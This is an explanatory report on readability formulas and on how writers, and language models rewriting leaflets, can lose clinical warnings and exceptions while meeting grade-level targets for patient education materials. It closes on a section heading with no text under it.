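# Readability scores and the loss of clinical caveats in simplified medical text

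## Health literacy, grade-level targets and clinical caveats

Patient education materials are the leaflets, discharge sheets and web pages that hospitals, charities and public agencies write for people without medical training. Health organisations in several countries ask writers to keep these texts at or below a set grade level. In the United States this is usually sixth grade, the reading level of a child of eleven or twelve. Writers check the level with a readability formula, which estimates how hard a text is from surface features such as sentence and word length. One concern is that writers can meet the target by leaving out warnings and exceptions that keep patients safe.

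The case for easy text starts from health literacy. The US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *Health Literacy in Healthy People 2030* defines personal health literacy as how well people can find, understand and use information and services to make health decisions for themselves and others. The earlier official definition covered understanding but not use. The current definition is paired with one for organisational health literacy, which is how far an organisation enables the people it serves to do these things. Under that second definition, an unreadable leaflet reflects the hospital's health literacy as well as the reader's.

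In 2003 the US Department of Education tested the literacy of about 19,000 adults in their homes, partly with health texts, forms and numbers. Weiss (2007), in *Health literacy and patient safety*, the American Medical Association's manual for clinicians, reports that 36% of adults had only basic or below-basic skills. Adults at the below-basic level could typically do little more than find the date on an appointment slip. One task was to read the label of an over-the-counter drug and find three substances that may interact with it. This was an intermediate task, which people with basic skills could not do reliably, so more than a third of adults would struggle to use a warning that is already on the label.

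In *Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes*, Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues (2011) reviewed 96 studies and found that people with low health literacy had more hospital stays and emergency visits, took medicines less accurately and misread labels more often. Elderly people with low health literacy also had higher death rates, the only finding for which the reviewers rated the evidence as strong. All the studies were observational, so they cannot show that easier leaflets would reduce these differences. However, *General and disease-specific health literacy in patients with heart failure* (2026) found no statistically significant association between health literacy and hospital stays, emergency visits or deaths.

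Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues asked 395 adults about the labels on five common medicines. One instruction, to take two tablets by mouth twice daily, has no word longer than two syllables. Of the patients with low literacy, 70.7% could state it correctly. Only 34.7% could show how many pills that makes in a day, according to HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients*.

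### Where the sixth-grade target comes from

Papers on patient materials usually credit the grade-level target to the American Medical Association (AMA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The AMA's part is easy to trace to Weiss, who advises writers to stay "at or below the 6th-grade level" because the average American adult reads at about the eighth-grade level, and the average person on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, reads at the fifth. Most adults can therefore read text written at the fifth- or sixth-grade level. Weiss suggests third- to fifth-grade text for practices with many patients at risk of low literacy.

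The reading level the NIH recommends for easy-to-read health materials has risen since 2008. In September of that year, *How to Write Easy-to-Read Health Materials*, a guide on the NIH's public health information website MedlinePlus, gave a range of about fourth to sixth grade. By September 2012 the guide had raised this to sixth or seventh, and a later, undated version recommends seventh or eighth. Researchers cite different figures. *The readability of total elbow arthroplasty educational materials* (2026) attributes a sixth-grade limit to the NIH, while *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* attributes a seventh- to eighth-grade limit to it.

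Other bodies set different targets. In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) list targets of grade 5 to 6 or below from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for adults with low health literacy, grades 6 to 9 from Britain's National Health Service, and grade 8 from two Australian state health departments. They add that the rationale for these thresholds "is not transparent" and that the evidence behind them is unclear. This criticism seems fair, because Weiss's reasoning supports making a text easier than most medical writing but does not show that patients are affected differently by a text at grade 6 than by one at grade 8.

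Actual patient materials are written well above all of these targets. *Readability of Patient Education Materials From High-Impact Medical Journals* (2021) covered 2,585 patient texts that leading journals published between 1998 and 2018. Their average grade was between 11.2 and 13.8, depending on the formula. Only 2.1% met a sixth-grade limit, and only 8.2% met an eighth-grade limit. None of the 25 web pages in the elbow-replacement paper were at the sixth-grade level, and their average grade was 12.1. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reports that average grades ranged from the 8th to the 15th across medical fields and did not improve between 2001 and 2022.

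### What a formula measures and what a language model does

The most widely used formula in this literature is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which Microsoft Word has long included in its grammar checker. It converts average sentence length and average word length into a US school grade, and a lower grade means an easier text. Another common formula, SMOG (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook), is based on the number of words with three or more syllables. Weiss recommends Flesch-Kincaid as a useful guide but warns that it will give a grade even to a row of meaningless x's broken up by spaces and full stops. Weiss also points out that a doctor and a patient with equal reading skill may get very different amounts out of the same medical text.

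Lowering a text by several grades by hand is slow, and many health organisations and researchers now try using large language models instead. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text one word or part of a word at a time. When a user pastes in a leaflet and asks for a simpler version, the model writes a new text based on the leaflet rather than replacing the hard words in the original. Nothing guarantees that the new text will include every statement in the leaflet.

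In *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave 60 pages from American heart, cancer and stroke charities to three mid-2024 chatbots with the instruction "Translate to a fifth-grade reading level". The original pages averaged about grade 10, and the rewrites averaged between grade 5.6 and 7.6, depending on the model. The instruction did not mention length, but the rewrites were much shorter. Pages from the cancer charity went from an average of 954 words to fewer than 250.

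Reviewers compared every rewrite with its original and found inaccuracies in only four of the 180. Two of these altered a qualification. An original page on papillomas, small growths in the milk ducts of the breast, said that "Sometimes they can be painful", but the rewrite said they "won't hurt you". Another page advised readers to practise bathroom transfers with a therapist first, and the rewrite changed the therapist to "your helper". In the other two, the model made a disease name too vague, for example by calling mitral valve stenosis "a sticky valve". The low error rate is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers looked for changed or misrepresented meaning and did not count omissions separately. The rewrites had lost roughly half to three quarters of their words, so omissions are the more likely problem.

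### Kinds of caveat

Patients don't need most of what a shorter text leaves out. Weiss tells writers to limit content to what patients need to know, and the manual illustrates the advice with two handouts on strep throat, one with 274 words at a tenth-grade level and the other with 43 words at a sixth-grade level. The short one drops the name of the bacterium, the list of symptoms and the explanation of rheumatic fever. It keeps the instruction to take the pills for the full ten days even after feeling better, and the warning that stopping early can cause serious heart problems. But it also drops the long version's last sentence, about a different medicine for patients with a penicillin allergy. The short handout does not name penicillin, so a patient whose prescriber forgot to ask about allergies could read all of it without noticing the problem.

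That sentence about allergy is a clinically important caveat, meaning a warning, exception, condition or limit whose omission could lead a reader to act differently and be harmed.

| Kind of caveat | Example |
|---|---|
| Contraindication (who must not have the treatment) | Do not take this medicine if you have ever had an allergic reaction to penicillin. |
| Stop-and-call sign | Stop taking lisinopril and get emergency help if your lips, tongue or face swell. |
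| Dose condition | Take no more than eight 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets in 24 hours. |
| Exception for a subgroup | Drink plenty of fluids, unless your heart failure team has given you a daily limit. |
| Follow-up duty | Have regular blood tests for as long as you take methotrexate. |
| Statement of uncertainty | A normal mammogram makes breast cancer less likely but does not rule it out. |

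These kinds of caveat overlap, but distinguishing them is useful because they are lost in different ways. A dose condition usually sits inside the instruction it limits, so a writer who keeps the instruction has a fair chance of keeping the condition. An exception for a subgroup concerns a minority of readers and often comes at the end of a paragraph, where it looks like a detail. A statement of uncertainty may depend on a single word or phrase, such as "may" or "in some patients", which a writer can delete while keeping the rest of the sentence.

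Cutting boilerplate improves a text. Phrases such as "consult your doctor", "results may vary" and "this page is not medical advice" sound cautious, but they fit any text on any illness and give the reader nothing specific to do. A reasonable test of a caveat is whether reading it would change what the reader does. "Call the clinic the same day if the redness spreads" passes because it gives a sign, an action and a time limit. "Talk to your doctor if you have any concerns" mostly fails because the patient who most needs to call may not know there is a reason for concern. The distinction also matters when counting caveats. If a rewrite replaces three specific warnings with one general line about seeing a doctor, a careless count will still record that it kept a warning.

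### The claim under test

A readability score is an easily measured proxy for comprehension, which is what readers can correctly recall, explain or do after reading. Software can score a leaflet in seconds and, as Mac and colleagues note, can monitor materials at scale, whereas testing a leaflet on patients requires finding and interviewing them. Weiss and MedlinePlus both advise writers to test drafts on readers as well, and the National Academy of Medicine's *Health Literacy Principles* describes reading level as only one component of easy-to-read material. However, a manager can audit a grade level more easily than reader testing or the other components.

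A readability score may describe texts fairly well when nobody is writing for the score but mislead once people do, because some ways of lowering a grade don't help the reader. Mac and colleagues think that there can be too much focus on reaching "potentially arbitrary" grades, and that lowering a text to about grade 6 to 8 may harm its cohesion and risk removing key messages. The claim that patients lose caveats when people write for a score rests on four premises, each of which can be false even if the other three are true.

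1. The score ignores content. For readability formulas this is close to certain, as Weiss's row of x's shows. It is less obvious for other kinds of score, such as a person's rating of how professional a text seems, since a rater may well notice a missing warning.

2. Caveats often cost score. Many of them need an "if" or an "unless", a drug name or a long medical word, and these tend to raise the grade. But some caveats are short, and others become shorter in plain words. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a study of 85 adults that recommended replacing "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun". The plainer wording keeps the warning and should lower the grade.

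3. People and models optimise the score. Will and colleagues asked for a fifth-grade text because earlier work had come closer to the sixth-grade limit by aiming below it, which is optimising in a plain sense. A writer who drafts for the patient and runs the formula once at the end is doing something else. Caveats can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the grade. Weiss's strep handout lost its allergy sentence under advice to cut detail as well as to write simply, and the pair of handouts cannot show which advice was responsible.

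4. The lost caveats matter to patients. A missing sentence does little harm if it was boilerplate, or if the prescriber and the pharmacist cover the same point in person. It also does less harm if readers would not have understood it anyway, and many do not understand the warnings they get now: *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* cites research in which 53% of patients had difficulty interpreting the warning stickers on medicine containers. For someone reading alone at home, with no clinician to ask, the text may be the only place where the caveat could have appeared.

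## What readability formulas count and how a caveat changes the score

Researchers build a readability formula by regression. They measure how hard people find a set of passages, count features in them, and look for the equation that best predicts difficulty from the counts. The equation can then be applied to new texts. McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, reports that word length and sentence length predict difficulty best. Long words tend to be precise, so readers must work harder to identify their full meaning. Long sentences usually have complex grammar, which strains the reader's memory.

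The table gives four widely used formulas.

| Formula | Equation | Easier text scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (1948) | 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word | Higher |
| Dale-Chall (1948) | 0.1579 × percentage of words not on a list of familiar words + 0.0496 × words per sentence + 3.6365 | Lower |
| SMOG (1969) | 3 + square root of the number of words with three or more syllables in 30 sentences | Lower |
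| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (1975) | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | Lower |

Flesch Reading Ease scores normally fall between 0 and 100. SMOG and Flesch-Kincaid give a school grade directly, while a conversion table turns the Dale-Chall result into a range of grades. The Dale-Chall list has about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders knew.

### What the formulas were calibrated on

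Flesch Reading Ease, Dale-Chall and SMOG all go back to the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons in Reading, a set of short passages with questions for schoolchildren that first appeared in the 1920s. According to Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Rudolf Flesch used the lessons for an equation that predicted the grade of the children who could answer at least 75% of the questions on a passage. Giles (2026) recounts in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* that Flesch admitted in 1948 that children's grades were not the best criterion for general readability, but had no comparable data on adults. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) report in *Why Readability Formulas Fail* that the publishers of the lessons meant them as practice exercises and never as a measure of comprehension.

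The Flesch-Kincaid formula began with the US Navy, which wanted to know whether its trainees could read its manuals. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 trainees on 18 passages from those manuals, averaging 170 words each. They blanked out every fifth word and asked the trainees to fill in the gaps. A standard reading test gave each trainee a reading grade. The researchers then gave each passage the grade at which half of the readers could fill in at least 35% of the gaps. Regression on these 18 grades produced the equation that many hospitals now use to check leaflets.

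Kincaid and colleagues' new formula missed the tested grade by more than one grade on 13 of the 18 passages, and by more than three on five of them, although they describe readability formulas as accurate only to within one grade. The formula put a passage on saluting at grade 9.3, but trainees reading at grade 5.8 could cope with it. It put a passage on uniforms at 6.6, but that passage needed grade 9.8. The equation was fitted to these same passages, so errors on other kinds of text could well be larger.

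A "sixth-grade" text also means different things under different formulas, because they use different standards of understanding. Dale-Chall predicts the grade of a pupil who can answer half of the questions about a text. SMOG predicts the grade needed to answer all of them. McLaughlin found that SMOG scores are usually about two grades higher than Dale-Chall scores, and put SMOG's typical error at about 1.5 grades. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, a guidance page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that grades for the same text can differ by several levels. A grade-level target is therefore fairly imprecise if it doesn't name a formula.

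### No term for content

The Flesch-Kincaid equation, like the other three formulas, has no term for meaning, so Weiss's row of x's gets a grade. "Take ten tablets twice a day" gets the same Flesch-Kincaid grade as "Take two tablets twice a day", because "ten" and "two" each have one syllable. Shuffling the words within a sentence doesn't change the grade either.

Bruce and colleagues list other sources of difficulty that the formulas reflect only indirectly, if at all. These include how well the sentences connect, how many inferences the reader must make, how many items the reader must remember and how much background knowledge the text assumes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *What Makes the Index Different from Other Communication Guidelines and Readability Formulas?* calls the formulas a mechanical "count" that leaves out the audience and the purpose.

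Even the number of sentences can be ambiguous, particularly in lists. Suppose a leaflet has the line "Call your doctor if you have:" followed by three bullets, "muscle pain", "dark urine" and "yellow skin". If a program treats the whole list as one sentence, the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 4.8. If the writer puts a full stop after each bullet and the program counts three sentences, the same words get a grade of 1.7. AHRQ tells writers to remove headings and bulleted points before running a computerised formula. This avoids the ambiguity, but if a leaflet lists its warning signs in bullets, the grade won't cover them.

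### Deleting or rewriting a warning

Here is a short set of instructions for a tablet:

> Take one tablet twice a day with food. Stop taking it and call your doctor immediately if you develop muscle pain, dark urine or yellowing of the skin.

The dose sentence has 8 words and 9 syllables. The warning has 20 words and 32 syllables. Together they make 28 words, 41 syllables and 2 sentences, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 1.464 − 15.59, or about 7.1, just over one grade above a sixth-grade target.

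One way to meet the target is to delete the warning. Another is to keep the dose sentence and rewrite the warning in plainer words:

> Take one tablet twice a day with food. Watch for muscle pain, dark urine or yellow skin. If you get any of these, stop the pills and call your doctor right away.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
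| Original | 28 | 2 | 41 | 7.1 | 68.7 |
| Warning deleted | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 103.5 |
| Warning rewritten | 32 | 3 | 39 | 3.0 | 92.9 |

The rewritten version keeps all three signs and both actions. It has more words than the original but scores four grades lower. A hospital that only requires a leaflet to score at or below sixth grade would accept either revision. But a person or program that always prefers a lower grade would choose the version with no warning, which scores about two grades below the rewrite. Flesch Reading Ease ranks the three versions in the same order.

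Under SMOG, by contrast, deleting the warning doesn't lower the grade any further once a writer has replaced the long words. The original warning has three words of three or more syllables ("immediately", "develop" and "yellowing"), and neither revision has any. McLaughlin designed SMOG for samples of 30 sentences, so it doesn't strictly apply to a text this short. If a 30-sentence leaflet had long words at the same rate as the original, its SMOG grade would be about 9.7. At the rate of either revision, it would be 3, the lowest possible grade.

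The easiest passage in the Navy study was at grade 5.5, so the table's grades of 0.8 and 3.0 are extrapolations well below anything Kincaid and colleagues tested. They don't mean that a first-grader could follow the dose instruction. Scores for one or two sentences also vary much more than scores for a whole leaflet. The example is useful for showing whether an edit raises or lowers the grade.

### When deleting a sentence lowers the grade

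Whether a deletion lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on how the deleted sentence compares with the rest of the text. Let the full text have *W* words in *S* sentences. The sentence to be deleted has *w* words and an average of *a* syllables per word. The remaining text has an average of *L* words per sentence and *b* syllables per word. The grade then falls by:

> 0.39 × (*w* − *L*) ÷ *S* + 11.8 × (*w* ÷ *W*) × (*a* − *b*)

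If the result is negative, the deletion raises the grade. The 0.39 term is positive when the sentence is longer than the average of the rest, and the 11.8 term is positive when its words have more syllables on average. If only one term is positive, the deletion lowers the grade when that term outweighs the other. Deleting the tablet warning lowers the grade from 7.1 to 0.8, with 2.3 grades of the fall due to the sentence's extra length and 4.0 due to its longer words.

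Some warnings improve a text's score. Adding "Do not crush it" to the dose sentence lowers the grade from 0.8 to −0.5. "Avoid alcohol" is shorter, but its two words have five syllables, and adding it instead raises the grade from 0.8 to 2.9.

A single sentence affects the grade less in a longer text. For example, a leaflet might have 25 ordinary sentences of 12 words each, averaging 1.4 syllables per word, and five warnings as long and as wordy as the one about muscle pain. Its grade would be 6.7. Deleting one warning lowers the grade by less than 0.2, deleting four brings it to 5.9, and deleting all five brings it to 5.6. To get below grade 6, a writer has to cut most of the warnings, rewrite them, or change many of the other sentences. The temptation to delete warnings comes from their combined effect on the grade, which a reviewer who checks each deletion separately may not notice.

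The other formulas have similar conditions. Under SMOG, deleting a sentence lowers the grade when that sentence has more long words than the average sentence in the rest of the text. Sentence length has no separate effect. Dale-Chall gives sentence length a small weight, so three extra words per sentence raise the score about as much as one extra percentage point of unfamiliar words.

### Hedges and drug names

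If the formulas penalised caution, adding a hedge would raise the grade. With short hedges the opposite can happen.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug causes bleeding. | 4 | 6 | 3.7 |
| This drug may cause bleeding. | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| In some patients, this drug causes bleeding. | 7 | 10 | 4.0 |
| This drug sometimes causes bleeding. | 5 | 8 | 5.2 |
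| This drug potentially causes bleeding. | 5 | 10 | 10.0 |

Adding "may" improves the score by more than three grades, mostly because the verb changes from "causes" to "cause" and loses a syllable. The gain is much smaller in the plural, where the verb doesn't change. "These drugs cause bleeding" scores 0.7 and "These drugs may cause bleeding" scores 0.5.

Adding a one-syllable word such as "may" lengthens the sentence, which raises the grade, but it usually also lowers the average number of syllables per word, which reduces the grade. The two effects cancel when the average number of syllables per word is about 1 + 0.033 × the average number of words per sentence, which is 1.5 for 15-word sentences. In a text close to those averages, adding or removing a "may" barely changes the grade. If simplified texts lose hedges of this kind, the aim of lowering the grade is unlikely to be the main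 reason.

The formulas therefore rate many caveats as harder to read because they are written in long sentences and long words, not because they express caution. In the table, the sentence with "potentially" scores more than nine grades higher than the one with "may", although both leave open whether the patient will bleed.

Drug and disease names are harder to shorten. "Do not take this drug with clarithromycin" scores 5.7 because the antibiotic's name has five syllables. "Do not take this drug with some other drugs" gets a better score, 1.0, but doesn't tell the patient which drugs to avoid. Dale-Chall also favors the vague wording, since few drug names are likely to be on its list of words that fourth-graders know.

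Repeating a long name worsens the score. McLaughlin instructed SMOG users to count a long word each time it appears. Kincaid and colleagues expected repeated technical words to push the grades of Navy manuals above the difficulty that technicians actually experienced. A grade should likewise overstate the difficulty for a patient who has taken methotrexate for ten years and reads its name on every box. Replacing "methotrexate" with "your medicine" improves the score but may make the text less clear to this patient, especially if they take several medicines.

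Anderson and Davison (1986) argue in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* that long words are often not hard. They cite an estimate that about 139,000 of the 240,000 different words in printed school English are derivatives or compounds, such as "helplessness" and "rustproof", whose meaning a reader can work out from the parts. They add that poor readers may struggle to break such words up, which matters for patient leaflets because they are partly for people who read poorly. A drug name like "clarithromycin" has no familiar parts to help any reader. Short words can also be hard. "Stent" and "gout" have one syllable each, but many patients would need both explained.

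When a readability score comes out too high, AHRQ suggests that the writer circle the long words and consider whether readers are likely to know them, then do the same for short words that might be difficult. A writer who works this way can keep a necessary drug name and accept a slightly higher grade level.

### Splitting sentences and losing conditions

Cutting a long sentence in two is one of the easiest ways to lower a Flesch-Kincaid grade. In a leaflet that averages 15 words per sentence, splitting every sentence in half without changing any words lowers the grade by 2.9. Kincaid and colleagues noted in 1975 that a writer can "cut sentences in two" when a formula includes sentence length, whereas word length is harder to manipulate. They kept sentence length anyway because it improved the predictions.

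Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how much such changes could lower the grade of news text that computer systems had simplified. Inserting a full stop at a random point in every sentence lowered the average grade for one of the best systems from 5.0 to 1.4, although many of the new "sentences" were fragments. Replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" lowered it to 3.6, and doing both lowered it to 0.2. In a medical warning, the longest word will often be the name of the drug or the disease. Scores on two other automatic measures, which compare a system's output with simplifications written by people, fell moderately or hardly at all.

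Real editors split sentences more sensibly, but they can still lose the word that joined the two halves. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a school reading series. The original sentence said that a burned tree will "heal its own wounds by growing new bark". The adapted version stopped after "wounds" and began a new sentence with "It will grow new bark". The sentences are shorter, but readers now have to infer that growing bark is how the tree heals.

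In that passage, the reader has to infer the missing link. In a medical instruction, the link may be an "if" or an "unless", and removing it can change who should follow the instruction. The table shows four versions of the advice on fluids with its exception for heart failure.

| Version | Flesch-Kincaid grade | What happens to the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Drink plenty of fluids, unless your heart failure team has given you a daily limit. | 7.6 | Clear |
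| Drink plenty of fluids. Your heart failure team may have given you a daily limit. | 3.9 | Mentioned, but the reader must work out which instruction to follow |
| Drink plenty of fluids. | 3.7 | Lost |
| Has your heart failure team given you a daily limit for fluids? If so, stick to it. If not, drink plenty. | 2.3 | Clear |

The careless split lowers the score by almost four grades but gives a patient with a fluid limit an unqualified instruction to drink plenty. The last version also splits the sentence, but it keeps the condition and has the lowest grade of the four. In this example, a writer aiming only for the lowest grade could end up with the safest text, but they would have to think of that version first, which is harder than deleting a clause.

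Anderson and Davison review experiments on whether conjunctions help readers. Without one, either sentence in a pair can be read as the cause. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" might mean that moving the switch turned the lights off, or that someone moved the switch because the lights had gone off. In one study of such pairs, both fifth-graders and college students understood the relationship better when the text included a conjunction. A later study found the same for fifth- and eighth-graders, regardless of reading ability. The conjunction made the sentences longer, so a readability formula would have marked the better-understood versions as harder. These experiments dealt with causes, mostly using "because", and did not test "unless" in medical instructions, but readers who need a conjunction to see a cause probably also need one to see an exception.

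The position of the condition may also matter. In the later study, younger children found a sentence harder when the "because" clause came first, even though that put the cause before its effect. Moving a clause within a sentence does not change the number of words or syllables, so a formula cannot help a writer choose between "If you are pregnant, do not take this medicine" and "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant".

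## Whether a better score means better understanding

Grade-level targets are based on the assumption that patients understand a text better when it has a better score. Testing that assumption involves measuring the formula score, judged ease and comprehension. Judged ease is how easy readers say a text is, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Establishing comprehension requires testing readers on the text.

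A text can score as easy to read and still be misunderstood, even if it is one short instruction. "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.3. In Terry Davis's study of medicine labels, about twice as many patients with low literacy could repeat this instruction as could show how many tablets to take in a day. Patients who can repeat an instruction would probably also rate it as easy, so neither the readability score nor patients' ratings would have revealed the problem.

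### How well scores match readers' ratings

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested eight readability formulas on 60 plain-language summaries, which explain 10 scientific papers to people outside the field. Experts wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the others. An earlier research team had asked people to rate how easy each summary was to read, from 1 to 5. Cachola and colleagues compared the average ratings with the formulas' scores. They also had five language models rate the summaries, and instructed them not to use a readability formula.

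| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 0.16 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Weakest language model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.45 |
| Best language model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.56 |

A correlation of 1 means the measure and the ratings rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for. This share is less than 3% for Flesch-Kincaid, about 14% for Dale-Chall and about 31% for the best language model.

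Sixty summaries is a small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale-Chall. These intervals overlap a lot, so the ranking of the formulas is uncertain. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because summaries of the same paper resemble each other. The figures for the language models also come from the best of three prompts, which inflates them slightly. Flesch-Kincaid is the formula that researchers in this field use most, and even 0.40, the top of its interval, would be a disappointing correlation.

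Flesch Reading Ease did better than Flesch-Kincaid, although both use the same two counts with different weights. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) describes Flesch Reading Ease as weighting long words more and Flesch-Kincaid as weighting long sentences more. Relative to sentence length, word length counts nearly three times as much in Flesch Reading Ease as in Flesch-Kincaid. Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, which also depend mostly on the words, did better still. In these summaries, sentence length seems to be a weak indicator of how hard readers find a text. Spache is an exception, since it uses a list of familiar words and still did badly.

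One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, but its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 13.9, which is college level. The syndrome's long name raises the grade. The summary immediately defines the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", which helps the reader but makes the sentence longer.

Short technical terms cause the opposite error. Cachola and colleagues cite a medical abstract about a bile acid, full of abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE". Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 10.0, but the best language model gave it 1 out of 5 for reading ease. A patient leaflet that replaces "deep vein thrombosis" with "DVT" would usually score better for the same reason, whether or not its readers know the abbreviation.

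These errors can add up across whole collections of texts. Abstracts of computer science papers, written for specialists, had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.5. This was lower, and so easier, than the grade for any of the six collections for general readers that Cachola and colleagues examined, including a set of plain-language health summaries at 14.1. The best language model ranked the computer science abstracts as the least readable of all ten collections. Both methods ranked summaries written for children as the most readable, so the formula correctly identified the easiest texts.

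Cachola and colleagues advise researchers to stop using Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries and to combine Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau with language-model ratings. They limit this advice to summaries of scientific articles. It may not apply to patient leaflets, partly because leaflets vary more in difficulty. If all the texts in a sample are about equally hard, even a good measure will correlate weakly with ratings.

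### Where formulas do better

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures on five collections of English texts. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on how two measures rank the texts. Tau is usually lower than the correlation in the previous table. The table below leaves out plus and minus signs because some of the scales run in opposite directions.

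| Collection | What the difficulty label records | Flesch-Kincaid | Dale-Chall | Best language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | The level the writer aimed for | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 excerpts from books and Wikipedia | Which of two texts people found easier | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 897 explanations written by GPT-4 | Raters' choice of elementary, high school or graduate level | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
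| 117 explanations selected by hand | The same three levels | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 school science texts | The school grade the text was for | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Flesch-Kincaid did much better on the hand-selected explanations than on the scientific summaries, probably because the explanations range from elementary to graduate level, whereas all the summaries deal with research papers. The summaries come from the same research project as the 60 that Cachola and colleagues used, so the two low results for Flesch-Kincaid are not independent. In two of the collections, the labels record the level a text was meant for, not how easy anyone rated it, so those collections provide little evidence about judged ease.

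Simple counts matched or outperformed the formulas on four of the five collections. For the GPT-4 explanations, word count alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the raters' level, compared with 0.39 for the best formula. Belem and colleagues attribute this to a length bias, the raters' tendency to place longer explanations at a higher level. If patients judge leaflets in the same way, a rewrite could seem easier only because it leaves things out.

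The raters had also explained their choices, and Belem and colleagues sorted 90 of the explanations by type. Wording was the most common reason, but raters also mentioned factors that no readability formula includes. For texts at the two higher levels, they often mentioned the topic, such as a concept that students first meet in college chemistry. For elementary texts, they often mentioned examples and analogies.

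Belem and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to rate texts, one for "readability" and one for "professionalism". The professionalism model, which rates how much expertise a text demands, had an average rank of 4.2 among the 23 measures. The readability model, despite its name, had an average rank of 21.0, behind every formula. Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave nearly all the texts the same rating because they were clear and grammatical.

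Research on automatic simplification gives weaker results. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) compared eight formulas and 1,066 other text features with the ratings that fifteen people gave each of 600 simplified sentences. No feature's correlation with rated simplicity was much above 0.2, and none of the formulas was among the ten strongest features. Single sentences are a hard test for formulas designed for longer passages, but the pattern was similar when Cardon and Doğruöz repeated the analysis on 500 paragraphs.

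Other researchers have reported better results for the formulas. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) uses Flesch-Kincaid to assess simplicity and cites a 2021 study by Scialom and colleagues as showing that the formula had the highest correlation with human judgements. This need not conflict with the low figures above, since the highest correlation in a study can still be low. Cardon and Doğruöz also describe a 2024 study by Engelmann and colleagues in which Dale-Chall matched human judgements better than the language model GPT-3.5 did, and Flesch Reading Ease did worst. So language models do not always beat formulas, although the models in all these studies are now old. Formulas that use lists of familiar words seem a somewhat safer choice than those that count syllables.

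### Why judged ease is not comprehension

Readers who misunderstand a text often don't realize it, so even a sincere rating of how easy it was to read can be poor evidence of what they learned.

A higher simplicity rating may not mean better understanding. In the data that Cardon and Doğruöz analysed, sentences with fewer connecting words tended to be rated slightly simpler (a correlation of −0.17). But in the experiments that Anderson and Davison reviewed, readers better understood how two sentences were related when a conjunction joined them. The correlation is weak and the texts are different, so this is only suggestive, but removing an "unless" may make a warning look simpler while making it harder to follow.

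Missing content is a bigger problem for ratings of ease. Cachola and colleagues gave the language models they tested the summary but not the original paper, so the models could not detect omissions. A patient who has only a leaflet can't detect them either. By contrast, the people who rated the 600 simplified sentences also rated how well each one kept the meaning of the original. They tended to give lower meaning ratings to sentences that had lost more words, with a correlation of −0.39.

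Even a comprehension test can miss an omission. Suppose a leaflet says "Drink plenty of fluids" and leaves out the exception for people with heart failure. A patient with heart failure could rate the leaflet as very easy, answer every question about it correctly and then drink too much. Researchers can detect the omission only if they write the questions from the original text or from a list of what patients need to know. Cardon and Doğruöz mention a 2024 study by Agrawal and Carpuat that took a similar approach, using reading comprehension tests to measure how much meaning simplified texts preserved. Studies of medical texts simplified by language models usually don't test lay readers.

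Researchers can also measure reading effort directly by tracking readers' eyes. A 2025 eye-tracking study, *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease*, reached the conclusion in its title. A language model that predicts fairly well what readers say about a text may therefore be much worse at predicting how smoothly they read it. Smooth reading also doesn't guarantee comprehension, since people can read a vague sentence quickly and learn nothing from it.

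### How well scores predict comprehension

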